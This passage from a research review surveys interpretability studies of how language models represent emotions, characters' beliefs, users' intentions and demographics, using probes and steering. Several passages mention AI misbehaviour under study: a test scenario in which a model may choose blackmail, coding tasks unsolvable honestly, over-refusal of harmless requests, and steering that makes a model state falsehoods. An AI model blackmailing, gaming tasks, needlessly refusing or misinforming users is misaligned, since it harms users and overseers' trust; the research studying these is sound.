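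|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | Talks in keeping with the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hidden | Displays a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Neutral topic | Has an ordinary conversation about something else | 0.386 |
| Story writing | Tells a story whose characters feel something different | 0.760 |
| Discussing others | Talks about someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The classifier was most accurate when the character talked about somebody else's feelings. This may not be strong evidence of a lasting state, because in four of the five conditions a model wrote the introduction and the dialogue together, and traces of the emotion could have entered the character's words despite instructions to keep them out. The neutral-topic condition largely avoids this problem because its conversations were everyday dialogues without emotional content, and only the introduction was written to fit the emotion. Accuracy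 was lower in that condition, at 0.386.

That is still nearly six times chance, so information from the introduction reaches the later turns. But the introduction states the emotion, and attention can copy it forward. A classifier could pick up this copied information even if nothing in the model functions as the character's mood.

The classifier then failed on natural documents. Its scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content.

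The first of these observations is weaker evidence than it seems, because a working probe for lasting emotions should respond to some passages without emotional content, such as a widow's remarks about the train timetable. A reader who saw only a short excerpt could not tell this probe from a broken one without checking what had happened to the widow earlier. The low scores are better evidence, since a large collection of documents must contain many people with strong and lasting feelings.

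The failure therefore counts against a simple arrangement in which each emotion has one direction that stays active throughout a character's turns. It leaves several others open:

- The model may encode the state nonlinearly, in a way that a weighted sum of the activations cannot recover.
- It may use different directions for different characters. A single probe trained on many characters with random names could miss all of them.
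- It may store the emotion at earlier tokens and look it up when needed. Attention keeps a *key* and a *value* for every token. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier ones and copy information from their values.

The experiment with "her" directly supports the last of these, since the representation of the friend's emotion was weak in early layers and returned after the text mentioned her. If the model works this way, a monitor that reads one token at a time could miss a user's grief when the conversation moves to another subject.

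### Emotions a character holds back

The search did find a different kind of representation. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and shows another. In one, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is desperate about mounting medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the colleague will do well. The researchers paired each of 15 felt emotions with 14 displayed ones and generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairs. They then averaged the activations for each felt emotion, expecting to find a representation of what the character felt.

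The resulting vectors, which the researchers call *emotion deflection* vectors, were active mainly where a text implies an emotion that the speaker does not express. The "anger" vector was active when people said they weren't angry in situations where they might well be, and the "desperation" vector was active when someone brushed off a worried question as "just family stuff". The vectors for pleasant emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people rarely hide joy.

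Steering helps distinguish deflection from a hidden feeling. In one prompt, David is afraid because a man has threatened to kill him over a $30,000 debt. Without steering, David admits that he is afraid. With the fear-deflection vector added, he insists that he isn't afraid of anything. When the researchers instead subtract the ordinary "afraid" vector, he sounds much less afraid. He still describes the debt and the threat but calls the situation "a bit of a bind". The anger example is less clear, because David expresses hurt instead of fury but doesn't deny being angry.

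Deflection vectors differ from the ordinary vectors for the displayed emotion. After the researchers removed the main directions of the story-vector space, about 80 percent of each deflection vector's length remained, and the remainder still promoted words for the hidden emotion.

When users called the model useless or threatened to have it shut down, it typically answered calmly. The anger-deflection vector was active on those replies, but the ordinary "angry" vector was not. When users described an injustice, such as a neighbour beating his children, the model openly expressed a negative reaction and the deflection vector was inactive.

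The evidence does not support the conclusion that Claude is secretly angry when people insult it. The anger-deflection vector was built to respond to text such as a calm answer to an insult, whoever wrote it and whatever they felt. Adding deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model chose blackmail in a test scenario, although a vector for concealed anger might be expected to increase it. The anger-deflection vector was also active on some strongly positive messages, which the researchers cannot explain.

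A deflection vector might still be useful when a user claims to be fine, since an ordinary "sad" vector could miss any distress. Its activation would be a reason to ask a follow-up question, but it would not confirm that the user was hiding anything.

### Evidence from other models

Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work on how models organize the emotions of users. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, gave models 5,000 short situations, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probabilities of 135 emotion words. They made "optimism" a branch of "joy" if the model often considered joy likely when optimism was likely, and the reverse was less true:

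$$P(\text{joy} \mid \text{optimism}) > t \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{joy} \mid \text{optimism}) > P(\text{optimism} \mid \text{joy}),$$

where $t$ is a chosen threshold. Larger Llama models produced deeper trees, while GPT-2 produced no meaningful one. Agreement with a human emotion wheel did not rise steadily with size, however. On one measure the correlation was 0.38 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 for 70 billion and 0.51 for 405 billion.

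The study provides little evidence about attribution because the model is prompted to name the emotion in a sentence but not who feels it. The trees also come from the model's output probabilities. When Okawa and colleagues clustered internal activations instead, the groupings differed from established psychological ones.

In another experiment, the model's emotion labels depended on whose point of view it took. The largest Llama model labelled 2,700 scenarios as if it were a person from a given social group. Switching from an able-bodied person to a physically disabled one changed 744 labels, although the events were the same. When answering as a disabled person, the model labelled 26.5 percent of the scenarios "frustration". If a system uses a model to estimate a user's emotion, the model's idea of who the user is may therefore distort the estimate. But the person in the prompt was judging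 the emotion and did not necessarily feel it, so this experiment also leaves open whether the model can separate one person's emotion from another's.

No known study has tested present-speaker and other-speaker directions in an open model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* recovers a valence axis in two open models, but an axis found in stories does not separate two people in a conversation. The evidence for that distinction comes from a single model made by one company. Anthropic has published the prompt for the dialogues, so other researchers could repeat the two-by-two design on an open model and check the results against averaged word vectors.

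## How models represent other people's beliefs and intentions

Beliefs are a stricter test of attribution than emotions, because a person in a text can believe something that the text shows to be false. Psychologists test for this with false-belief stories. In one from BigToM, a public collection of such stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. The right answer to "What does Noor believe is in the pitcher?" is oat milk. In a second version she sees the swap, and the right answer is almond milk.

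Large models often pass such tests. Keller and Eisenmann describe an evaluation by Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 specially written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. Because the stories were new, GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers, but it could have learned a shortcut such as "if someone did not see the change, answer with whatever came first". Keller and Eisenmann also describe a test by Ullman, who altered a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. The character can now see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 often answered as if she were still deceived. It seems to have used a shortcut, although a model trained only on text might also fail because it poorly understands what people can see through transparent materials.

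*Doing Things with Words* (2025) gives another reason why correct answers are ambiguous. A model usually receives the whole story, so it is hard to tell whether its answer reflects the character's belief or the model's own access to everything that happened. If Noor sees the swap, a model can answer correctly by reporting what is in the pitcher, without considering what she believes.

### Probing and steering a character's belief

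Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a BigToM story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor, a character in the story, believed it. Each probe used the output of one attention head at the last token.

Many attention heads outside the first layers indicated whether the statement was true. Most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy on stories held out from training. Zhu and colleagues treat the label for whether the statement was true as the model's own belief, hence "self" in the title, but that label records only what is true in the story.

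They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate and had the model answer questions about both versions of each story. The direction that worked best came from a probe trained on both labels at once and pointed towards "the character believes this, and it is false". The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and intervention | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions correct |
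|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, "character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, combined direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, combined direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last column matters most, because a model can do well on false beliefs by always assuming that people are mistaken. Mistral improved by this measure, from 31 to 58 percent, but DeepSeek did not. Steering made DeepSeek better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, so it seems to have changed which answer the model favoured rather than how well it distinguished the two versions. Steering Mistral along the direction for the character's belief alone had no effect, even though that belief can be decoded from some of its attention heads.

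The combined direction also improved results somewhat on other tasks. In Mistral, it raised the share of story pairs answered correctly from 26 to 33 percent when the model had to predict what the character would do next, and from 16 to 22 percent when the model had to infer a belief from an action.

Later studies support the probing result but raise doubts about how steering works. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues found that belief representations are more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models, but that representations of a character's belief shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also distinguish beliefs in models that process video. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), steering on 1,000 belief scenarios strengthened the model's emotional inference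 and hypothesis generation but weakened its analytical questioning. Steering may therefore improve a model's answers for reasons that have little to do with beliefs.

BigToM's stories follow a template, so the probes could also be relying on a shortcut. A probe could combine "does not see" with the milk the story mentioned first, without representing anything about Noor. To rule this out, researchers have to trace how the model arrives at its answer.

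### How a model looks up what someone believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this in two Llama models, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 14 billion. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The researchers ask the model what Carla believes her container holds.

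Prakash and colleagues found that the models mark each character, container and drink as first or second, in the order they are mentioned. At the word "coffee", a model stores the marks for Carla and her container next to the mark for the drink. When the question names Carla and the container, the model uses their marks to find the drink's mark, "second", and then uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a *lookback*.

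They tested this by copying activations from another story, in which tea was the first drink and the right answer. When they copied the activation at the last token from a layer after the 56th in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the answer to either question. At those layers, the activation must have carried "the first one" rather than the name of a drink.

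If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, another lookback retrieves information about what Carla did and adds it to what Bob knows. The models therefore use the order of mention to keep track of who believes what, although this order might also fool a probe. Each test used 80 simple two-character stories that the models had already answered correctly, so the results explain how the models succeed on such stories but not why they fail on others.

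In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied a simpler conflict: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They randomized the order of the two sentences so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. The control mattered because, on a related task about who saw what, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 87 percent, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on the order of events. Models with 7 billion parameters from three families did well in either order.

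In these larger models, Steele and colleagues found a small set of directions that holds the colour. Directions trained to control answers about Anna's belief were 87 to 95 percent as effective at controlling answers about the real cup, so they do not distinguish belief from reality. A second set, at the end of the question, determines which colour the model retrieves. When the researchers copied the component along these directions from a context about a different object and colour, the answer always switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never to the colour in the copied context.

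Removing the component from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero, while a random removal of the same size did not reduce them. This is strong evidence that the model uses the component, at least for short sentences about colours. The experiment also shows that information can be readable at a point where the model doesn't use it to choose an answer. In a version of Qwen, a probe at the colour word distinguished believed colours from real ones with perfect accuracy, but the component there that controls the answer did not reflect this difference.

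This machinery may not be specific to minds. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles counterfactuals, fiction and references to other times. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes a control in which a printed bus schedule still shows an old departure time. The schedule is outdated in the same way as Noor's belief, but a schedule has no beliefs. If removing a "belief" direction also prevents a model from answering questions about the schedule, the direction probably keeps different versions of the facts separate. A chatbot could still use it to track a user's mistaken belief.

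### Desires and intentions in conversation

*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) moved from short stories to dialogues in which two people negotiate over camping supplies or one tries to persuade the other. The researchers copied activations from one instance of Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B into a second instance of the same model, which had to answer questions about each speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions without seeing the dialogue.

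In the negotiations, accuracy at the best layer was 36 to 41 percent for desires, 25 to 28 percent for beliefs and 15 to 21 percent for intentions. In the persuasion dialogues, it was about 90 percent for the intentions of the person being persuaded and about 44 percent for the persuader's. A single accuracy figure for "theory of mind" would hide these large differences. However, we can't conclude from these figures that intentions are harder to represent, because the questions have different sets of possible answers.

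Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their earliest layers. A simpler explanation is that activations there still closely resemble the original words, so the second instance may in effect be reading the dialogue and working out the answer itself. It may also interpret late-layer activations poorly, even if they contain the answer. The layer where this method works best is therefore poor evidence of where the first instance infers an intention.

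The study also gives an example of a model inferring what someone wants but not using that inference. The model correctly answers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, but offers water when told only to continue the conversation. When the prompt tells it to consider the partner's mental state, it makes a sensible offer. Li and colleagues report better dialogues after training the early layers to make mental states easier to read. This training changes the representations, so the improvement cannot show whether the original model used them.

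### Judging a request and refusing it

A chatbot's decision to help with a request may not match its assessment of that request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) studied this in two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token before the reply.

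Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. At the end of such a request, the model's activations resembled those for other harmless requests, but just before the reply they resembled those for requests that the model refuses. Harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted showed the reverse pattern. These mistakes show that the models encoded whether a request was harmful largely separately from whether they were about to refuse it.

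Interventions by Zhao and colleagues supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. When they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, changing the harmfulness component changed the answers, while changing the refusal component generally did not. The two directions were also nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in one Llama model.

A detector based on the harmfulness reading correctly classified 79 to 100 percent of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen requests, correctly classified 50 to 84 percent of them. A developer could use such a detector to find conversations that a chatbot has shut down without good reason.

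Zhao and colleagues took their examples from collections of harmful and harmless requests, so the direction reflects the content of the request rather than the intention behind it. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock. To distinguish them, a model would need evidence about the person, which the experiment did not vary. The same problem arises with suicidal intent, which a later section covers.

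### What the sender of a message wants

Far less is known about intention than about emotion, and some research on "intentions" concerns the model's own plans. For instance, in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) could read the next step of a coding task from a model's attention heads several tokens before the model began to write it. The study that comes closest to examining a user's intentions is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

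Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote messages in which someone shares a thing they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions differ only in the opening, where the sender either says they are proud of this one or asks for blunt comments. Both end with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In other messages the sender only implies the intention, by mentioning that the object is a birthday present for their mother or is going into a portfolio. Kwon also tested messages from senders who wanted either to vent or to find a solution, and from senders who wanted either support or practical help.

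The probes used the activation just before the reply to classify messages whose openings were not in the probes' training data. Kwon compared the probes with a classifier that only counts words.

| What the sender wants | How the message conveys it | Probe accuracy (%) | Word counts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism | Stated | 100 in six models | 46–48 |
| Recognition or criticism | Implied | 87–95 in six models | 65 |
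| To vent or to find a solution | Stated | 97–100 in two models | 79 |
| Support or practical help | Implied | 71–86 in six models | 57 |

Stated intentions are easier for the probes to detect than implied ones. Accuracy is lowest for the contrast between support and practical help, which is the most relevant one for a distressed user. Word counts are also a weak baseline for judging the probes, because they can't link "flaws" to "weaknesses" if only one of those words appeared in the training data. The averaged word vectors that Barenholtz used for emotion would be a stronger baseline.

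A probe for implied intentions can also pick up emotional tone, since a message about a birthday present is usually warmer than one about a portfolio. Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83 percent in one model and 63 percent in another, so the second model's probe may have relied heavily on warmth.

The models' responses did not always match the sender's intention. When senders wanted recognition, three of the six models withheld unrequested feedback only 57 to 65 percent of the time, although the probes identified the intention perfectly. The other three withheld it 82 to 93 percent of the time. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards "recognition" raised the rate from 65 to 98 percent. An explicit instruction raised it to 93 percent, while a vague suggestion to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 percent.

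Kwon takes this to mean that the models represent the intention but don't always act on it. The steering results only partly support this, because the same steering also suppressed criticism that users had asked for, which a model that respected their intentions would still have given. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of these users who received feedback fell from 77 to 7 percent.

The strongest random directions also had nearly as much effect as the learned one. Kwon counted how many of 24 replies contained feedback when the model was steered towards criticism, and subtracted the number when it was steered towards recognition. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was 14 for the learned direction and at most 13 for any of 48 random ones. With longer replies, the learned direction's difference fell to 4, below the random maximum of 12. In steering between support and practical help, the learned direction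 did no better than random directions in either model tested.

### A test for implied intention

Kwon's messages are all invented, including 23 written to sound more natural, and a character in a negotiation transcript is not talking to the model. A better test would start from pairs such as these:

- "I have to be at the housing office in an hour. The notice says we're out on the 14th."
- "I got back from the housing office an hour ago. The notice says we're out on the 14th."

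The two messages share a situation, a likely emotion and most of their words. The first sender probably wants practical advice before the appointment. The second has already seen the people who give that advice, and may want someone to talk to. Neither message states what its sender wants, so the researchers would first have to check that independent readers agree on this for each message, and drop the pairs where they disagree.

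A probe trained on other situations would then read the activation at the end of the shared sentence. The probe should outperform averaged word vectors, and the emotion vectors should give similar readings for both messages. The two messages also differ in tense, so the researchers would need other pairs in which "in an hour" and "an hour ago" give no information about what the sender wants. The probe's reading should be the same for both messages in each of these pairs.

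Raters who don't know which message prompted each reply would separately judge whether the reply offers practical steps or mainly responds to the person. If the model uses its representation of the sender's intention when replying, removing the direction should make the two sets of replies more alike than a random removal of the same size does. Steering should change the replies to ambiguous messages, but the model should still give advice when a sender plainly asks for it. The researchers would then repeat the test on real conversations in which users report afterwards what they had wanted, because outside readers can agree with one another and still be wrong about the sender.

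## How models represent social cues about their user

A model may respond to hints about a user's education and income even when they are irrelevant to the question. Suppose two users ask a chatbot, "I'm on warfarin and I took two ibuprofen for my knee this morning. Do I need to do anything?" One starts with "Quick question before my shift at the warehouse", the other with "Quick question before my lecture at the law school". These openings hint at different levels of education and income, but both users need the same warning because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in anyone who takes warfarin.

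Other social cues include politeness ("if it's not too much trouble"), status ("as your supervisor"), familiarity ("me again!"), urgency ("I have ten minutes") and signs of age, such as a mention of homework. Some of these cues should change the model's answer, for instance because a child needs a smaller dose of medicine than an adult.

If the two warfarin messages get different replies, the model's behaviour depends on the cue, and if a probe can tell the messages apart, the cue is decodable from the model's activations. Both results could hold without an internal estimate of the user's education causing the difference in replies, because the word "warehouse" could affect the reply in some other way, perhaps by making informal prose more likely. To show that the estimate caused the difference, researchers have to intervene on the estimate itself.

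### A user model in Llama 2

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, gave the first full account of a *user model*, a model's internal estimate of the person it is talking to. They studied the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find suitable real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generate 13,900 conversations in which the user played a given role.

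They trained two sets of linear probes. For the *reading* probes, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and took the activation at its final token. For the *control* probes, they took the activation at the end of the user's message. The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes worked better for steering, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's results.

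To test steering, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each user attribute whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They added the probe's weights to the activations in ten layers and generated replies for two contrasting users, for example one of high and one of low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then tried to match the replies to the users. With the control probes, it succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested direct and connecting flights without steering, but falsely claimed that there were no direct flights when steered towards low socioeconomic status.

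The researchers also built a dashboard that displays the estimates during a chat, and tried it with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, so the probe's estimate was wrong but consistent with how the model was treating him.

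### The user model or the wording

The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations using only short sequences of words and letters, without a language model, and it did about as well as the probes.

| Attribute | Guessing | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe | Replies matched after steering (control probe) |
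|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| Gender (2 groups) | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 | 93 |
| Education (3 groups) | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status (3 groups) | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 97 |

Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room for improvement it uses:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{wording-only accuracy}}{1 - \text{wording-only accuracy}}.$$

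For gender, the rounded figures give $(0.94 - 0.92)/(1 - 0.92) = 0.25$. The two-point difference is a quarter of the possible gain only because so little gain was possible, so Garg relies on the plain comparison here. Other probes pass the test easily. On one set of true and false statements, wording alone did no better than chance, while published truth probes trained on other statements scored 96 to 99 percent.

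Some of the cues are habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent. The probes' accuracy rises in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the probes use more than the raw text, but deeper layers might only make the same wording easier for a linear probe to use. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes a user model nor rules one out. The objection doesn't affect the steering results, which are based on how the replies change.

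*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) avoids part of this problem by separating what users say about themselves from the topics they discuss. Its simulated users either state an identity ("I am a 16-year-old") or give no personal details, then ask for advice on foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, so the probes couldn't learn from the training data that people who mention miso soup tend to be Asian. After conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B labelled 98.8 percent of users Asian, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero after neutral topics to 24.6 percent.

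Such a probe could still be detecting the topic, since miso soup is associated with Japan regardless of who mentions it. But the replies suggest that the models sometimes apply the association to the user. When a user who had discussed such topics asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. However, asking a model directly is a poor way to check what it assumes about a user, because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers when users asked about their own demographics.

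Even when users stated their gender, the probe for Llama assigned the wrong one up to 38.6 percent of the time if they discussed topics stereotypical of another gender. These readings need some caution, because the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" in neutral conversations without any hint of age. Neplenbroek and colleagues also added a sentence about the user before taking each reading, as Chen and colleagues did for their reading probes. The added sentence may prompt a model to infer something it would otherwise have ignored.

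Real conversations are a harder test. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that probes on Gemma and Llama models predicted users' demographic groups better than simple baselines, but only in some of the later layers. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts to try to predict what the model believes about the user, whether or not those beliefs are true. They identified these beliefs by asking the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including gender, education and trust in AI.

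In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on explicit statements of identity scored 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on the model's inferences in natural conversations scored 0.70. So a probe that detects the statement "I am a student" may miss cases where the model infers that a user is a student from how they write.

### What steering proves about the user model

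Chen et al., Neplenbroek et al. and Holmov et al. all show that changing a model's representation of the user can change what it writes, so the change is sufficient in the sense used in the first section. But none of them establishes that the representation accounts for the difference an ordinary cue makes. To test this for the warfarin question, researchers would have to make the model's estimate of the user's education the same for both messages and check whether the replies become more alike.

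In the closest experiment to this test, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards "no information" after stereotyped conversations in which the users had not said who they were. The models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions, such as the one about the festival. The representation could still be causing the stereotyped replies, because steering towards "no information" is different from removing a direction. Steering towards an identity that the user had stated worked much better. By the end of the conversation, the models rated the stated group as most likely in more than 77 percent of cases, despite the stereotyped topics.

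Holmov and colleagues added a comparison with random directions. They compressed each activation into 128 numbers and gave these to a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression so that this copy would give the same answers about the user as the original. Steering through the compressed representation changed 78 percent of Llama's multiple-choice answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering and 13 percent for random directions. This is strong evidence that steering can control what the model reports about the user, though the method has an advantage because it was built to affect those answers.

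Steering one attribute also changed 37 percent of the answers about the other attributes, which Chen and colleagues had assumed were independent. If steering towards "low income" also lowers the model's estimate of the user's education, either change could explain a simpler reply. Holmov and colleagues also report that changing the user's inferred intent can change whether the model refuses the same request, so a mistaken inference about the user could affect safety as well as style.

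*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a model's output back to the neurons that contribute to an inference about the user. In its examples, a user mentions a fact such as lifting heavy weights, then asks for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. One neuron responds to references to gender identity and pronouns. But the task forces the model to state a demographic guess, and the researchers call their dataset "relatively contrived". These neurons might matter less when the same user asks a question that doesn't call for such a guess, such as one about knee pain.

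### Politeness, power and familiarity

Most of this work studies demographic attributes, although Holmov and colleagues include the user's style of interaction. Relationship cues are harder to label because the same words can have several causes. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarizes Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, in which a speaker chooses between being direct, affirming the listener, minimizing the imposition and only hinting, depending on the power relation between the two people, their social distance and the size of the request. A very deferential message may therefore come from someone who feels subordinate, from a stranger or from someone asking a large favour, and a probe trained on polite and rude messages would not distinguish between these causes.

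In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies at five levels of politeness in three languages. The quality of the replies varied with politeness, but the effect differed across languages and models. They measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the models represent politeness or relationships.

In *T-FIX* (2025), experts assessed a model's explanations of why a text was polite. The model was reliable on obvious markers such as "please" and "thank you" but weaker on indirect and culturally specific politeness. For example, it treated one use of "we" as a sign of solidarity when the word referred to an institution. Explanations also differ from activations as evidence, because a model may represent a relationship that it explains badly. To separate politeness from power, researchers could vary the sender's rank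 and the wording one at a time.

### Emotion and trait scores among model agents

Social cues also pass between models. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) placed 50 agents in a simulated world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents all ran on the same Qwen model, but each had its own persona and memory, and none had a task. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. In every run, widespread early contact shrank to a few lasting pairs, meaning those in contact for at least seven consecutive hours.

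The researchers scored the agents' messages for 11 emotions and 241 traits. They derived the emotion directions from stories, following Anthropic's method. They then ran the finished messages through two other models, a small Llama for emotions and a different Qwen for traits, and projected those models' activations, rather than the agents' own, onto the directions. A high "loving" score therefore shows that the scoring model represented the message as loving, but not that the agent represented love when it wrote the message or that the recipient detected love in it.

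For each pair, the researchers took the scores of both agents during the two hours around their first contact and subtracted the average over all agents. They measured how aligned the two agents were by the cosine similarity between the results. Pairs whose emotions were aligned and unusually strong were 1.24 times as likely as the average pair to form a lasting bond in any hour of contact, and the figure for traits was 1.30. Similarity between the agents' personalities barely predicted whether they would form a lasting bond. But each score covers everything an agent wrote in those two hours, including messages to others, so alignment may reflect a topic that was popular at the time as well as how the two agents responded to each other.

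The amount of conversation predicted lasting pairs better than expression at first contact did. On runs not used for fitting, expression predicted them with an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Using how much the two agents talked and replied to each other, together with their earlier activity, gave an AUC of 0.75. Adding expression to message volume and reciprocity improved the prediction by only 0.001. The expression scores can help forecast which agents will stay in touch, but the study gives no evidence that emotional tone causes them to do so. To test this, researchers could rewrite the first messages in a different tone while keeping their content and number the same.

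The pattern also depends on the model. In the first run with agents based on Llama 4 Scout, emotionally aligned pairs were 1.39 times as likely as average to last, but over ten runs the figure was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

### Adapting to a user and stereotyping them

The same estimate of a user can make a model's answers more or less helpful to them. In an example from Holmov and colleagues, a model that estimates a lower income suggests more affordable travel, which a user on a tight budget might welcome. In Chen and colleagues' study, one participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and set the model's estimate of his socioeconomic status to low, and the model cut the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set the model's estimate of their gender to male. But removing every effect of gender would not have helped the man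 who received suggestions for dresses, because he would have been happy with a conventional answer for men.

Researchers need an independent standard to tell a better answer from one that is merely different. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), which tests how stored user profiles affect emotional advice, scores the models' recommendations against an expert ranking. For factual questions, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes a system that removes identity cues irrelevant to the question, generates the content, and then adapts the style to the user.

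For the warfarin question, this approach would give both users the same warning about bleeding, with more medical vocabulary for one of them if that helps. Deciding which cues don't matter is the difficult step. A system might discard the warehouse job as a sign of social class, but someone at higher risk of bleeding who lifts crates all day may need advice about cuts and knocks that the law student doesn't.

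## What steering emotion vectors does to a model's choices

Changes in a model's decisions are better evidence that an emotion vector matters than changes in its wording, because adding a "sad" vector directly makes sad words more likely. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it chose between activities, decided whether to blackmail someone, and worked on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly.

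### Which activities the model prefers

The researchers listed 64 activities and had Claude choose between two at a time. Asking about every pair in both orders took 4,032 questions. They turned the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A higher score means Claude chose the activity more often. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

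They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector was active on the words describing the activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower scores (r = −0.74).

For the causal test, they added a vector to the activations on the words for half of the activities and left the other half alone. The strength was 0.5, a push half as long as an average activation. On average, "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores follow the standard Elo formula, an activity that gains 212 points wins

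$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-212/400}} \approx 0.77$$

of its comparisons with activities that used to be its equals. One that loses 303 points wins about 15 percent. The shifts are substantial, but the fraud would need almost 800 points to draw level with formatting tables.

Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering closely followed each vector's earlier correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85). A general disturbance of the model would not produce this pattern. It is less clear what the changed answers mean, because adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data" may make the activity seem different rather than make the model want the same activity more.

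These preferences seem to come largely from pretraining. The base version of Claude ranked the activities similarly, except for unsafe and misaligned ones, which the post-trained version ranked lower. But the link between emotion vectors and preferences may not hold in other models, since Hong found the opposite relationship in Llama 3.1 8B.

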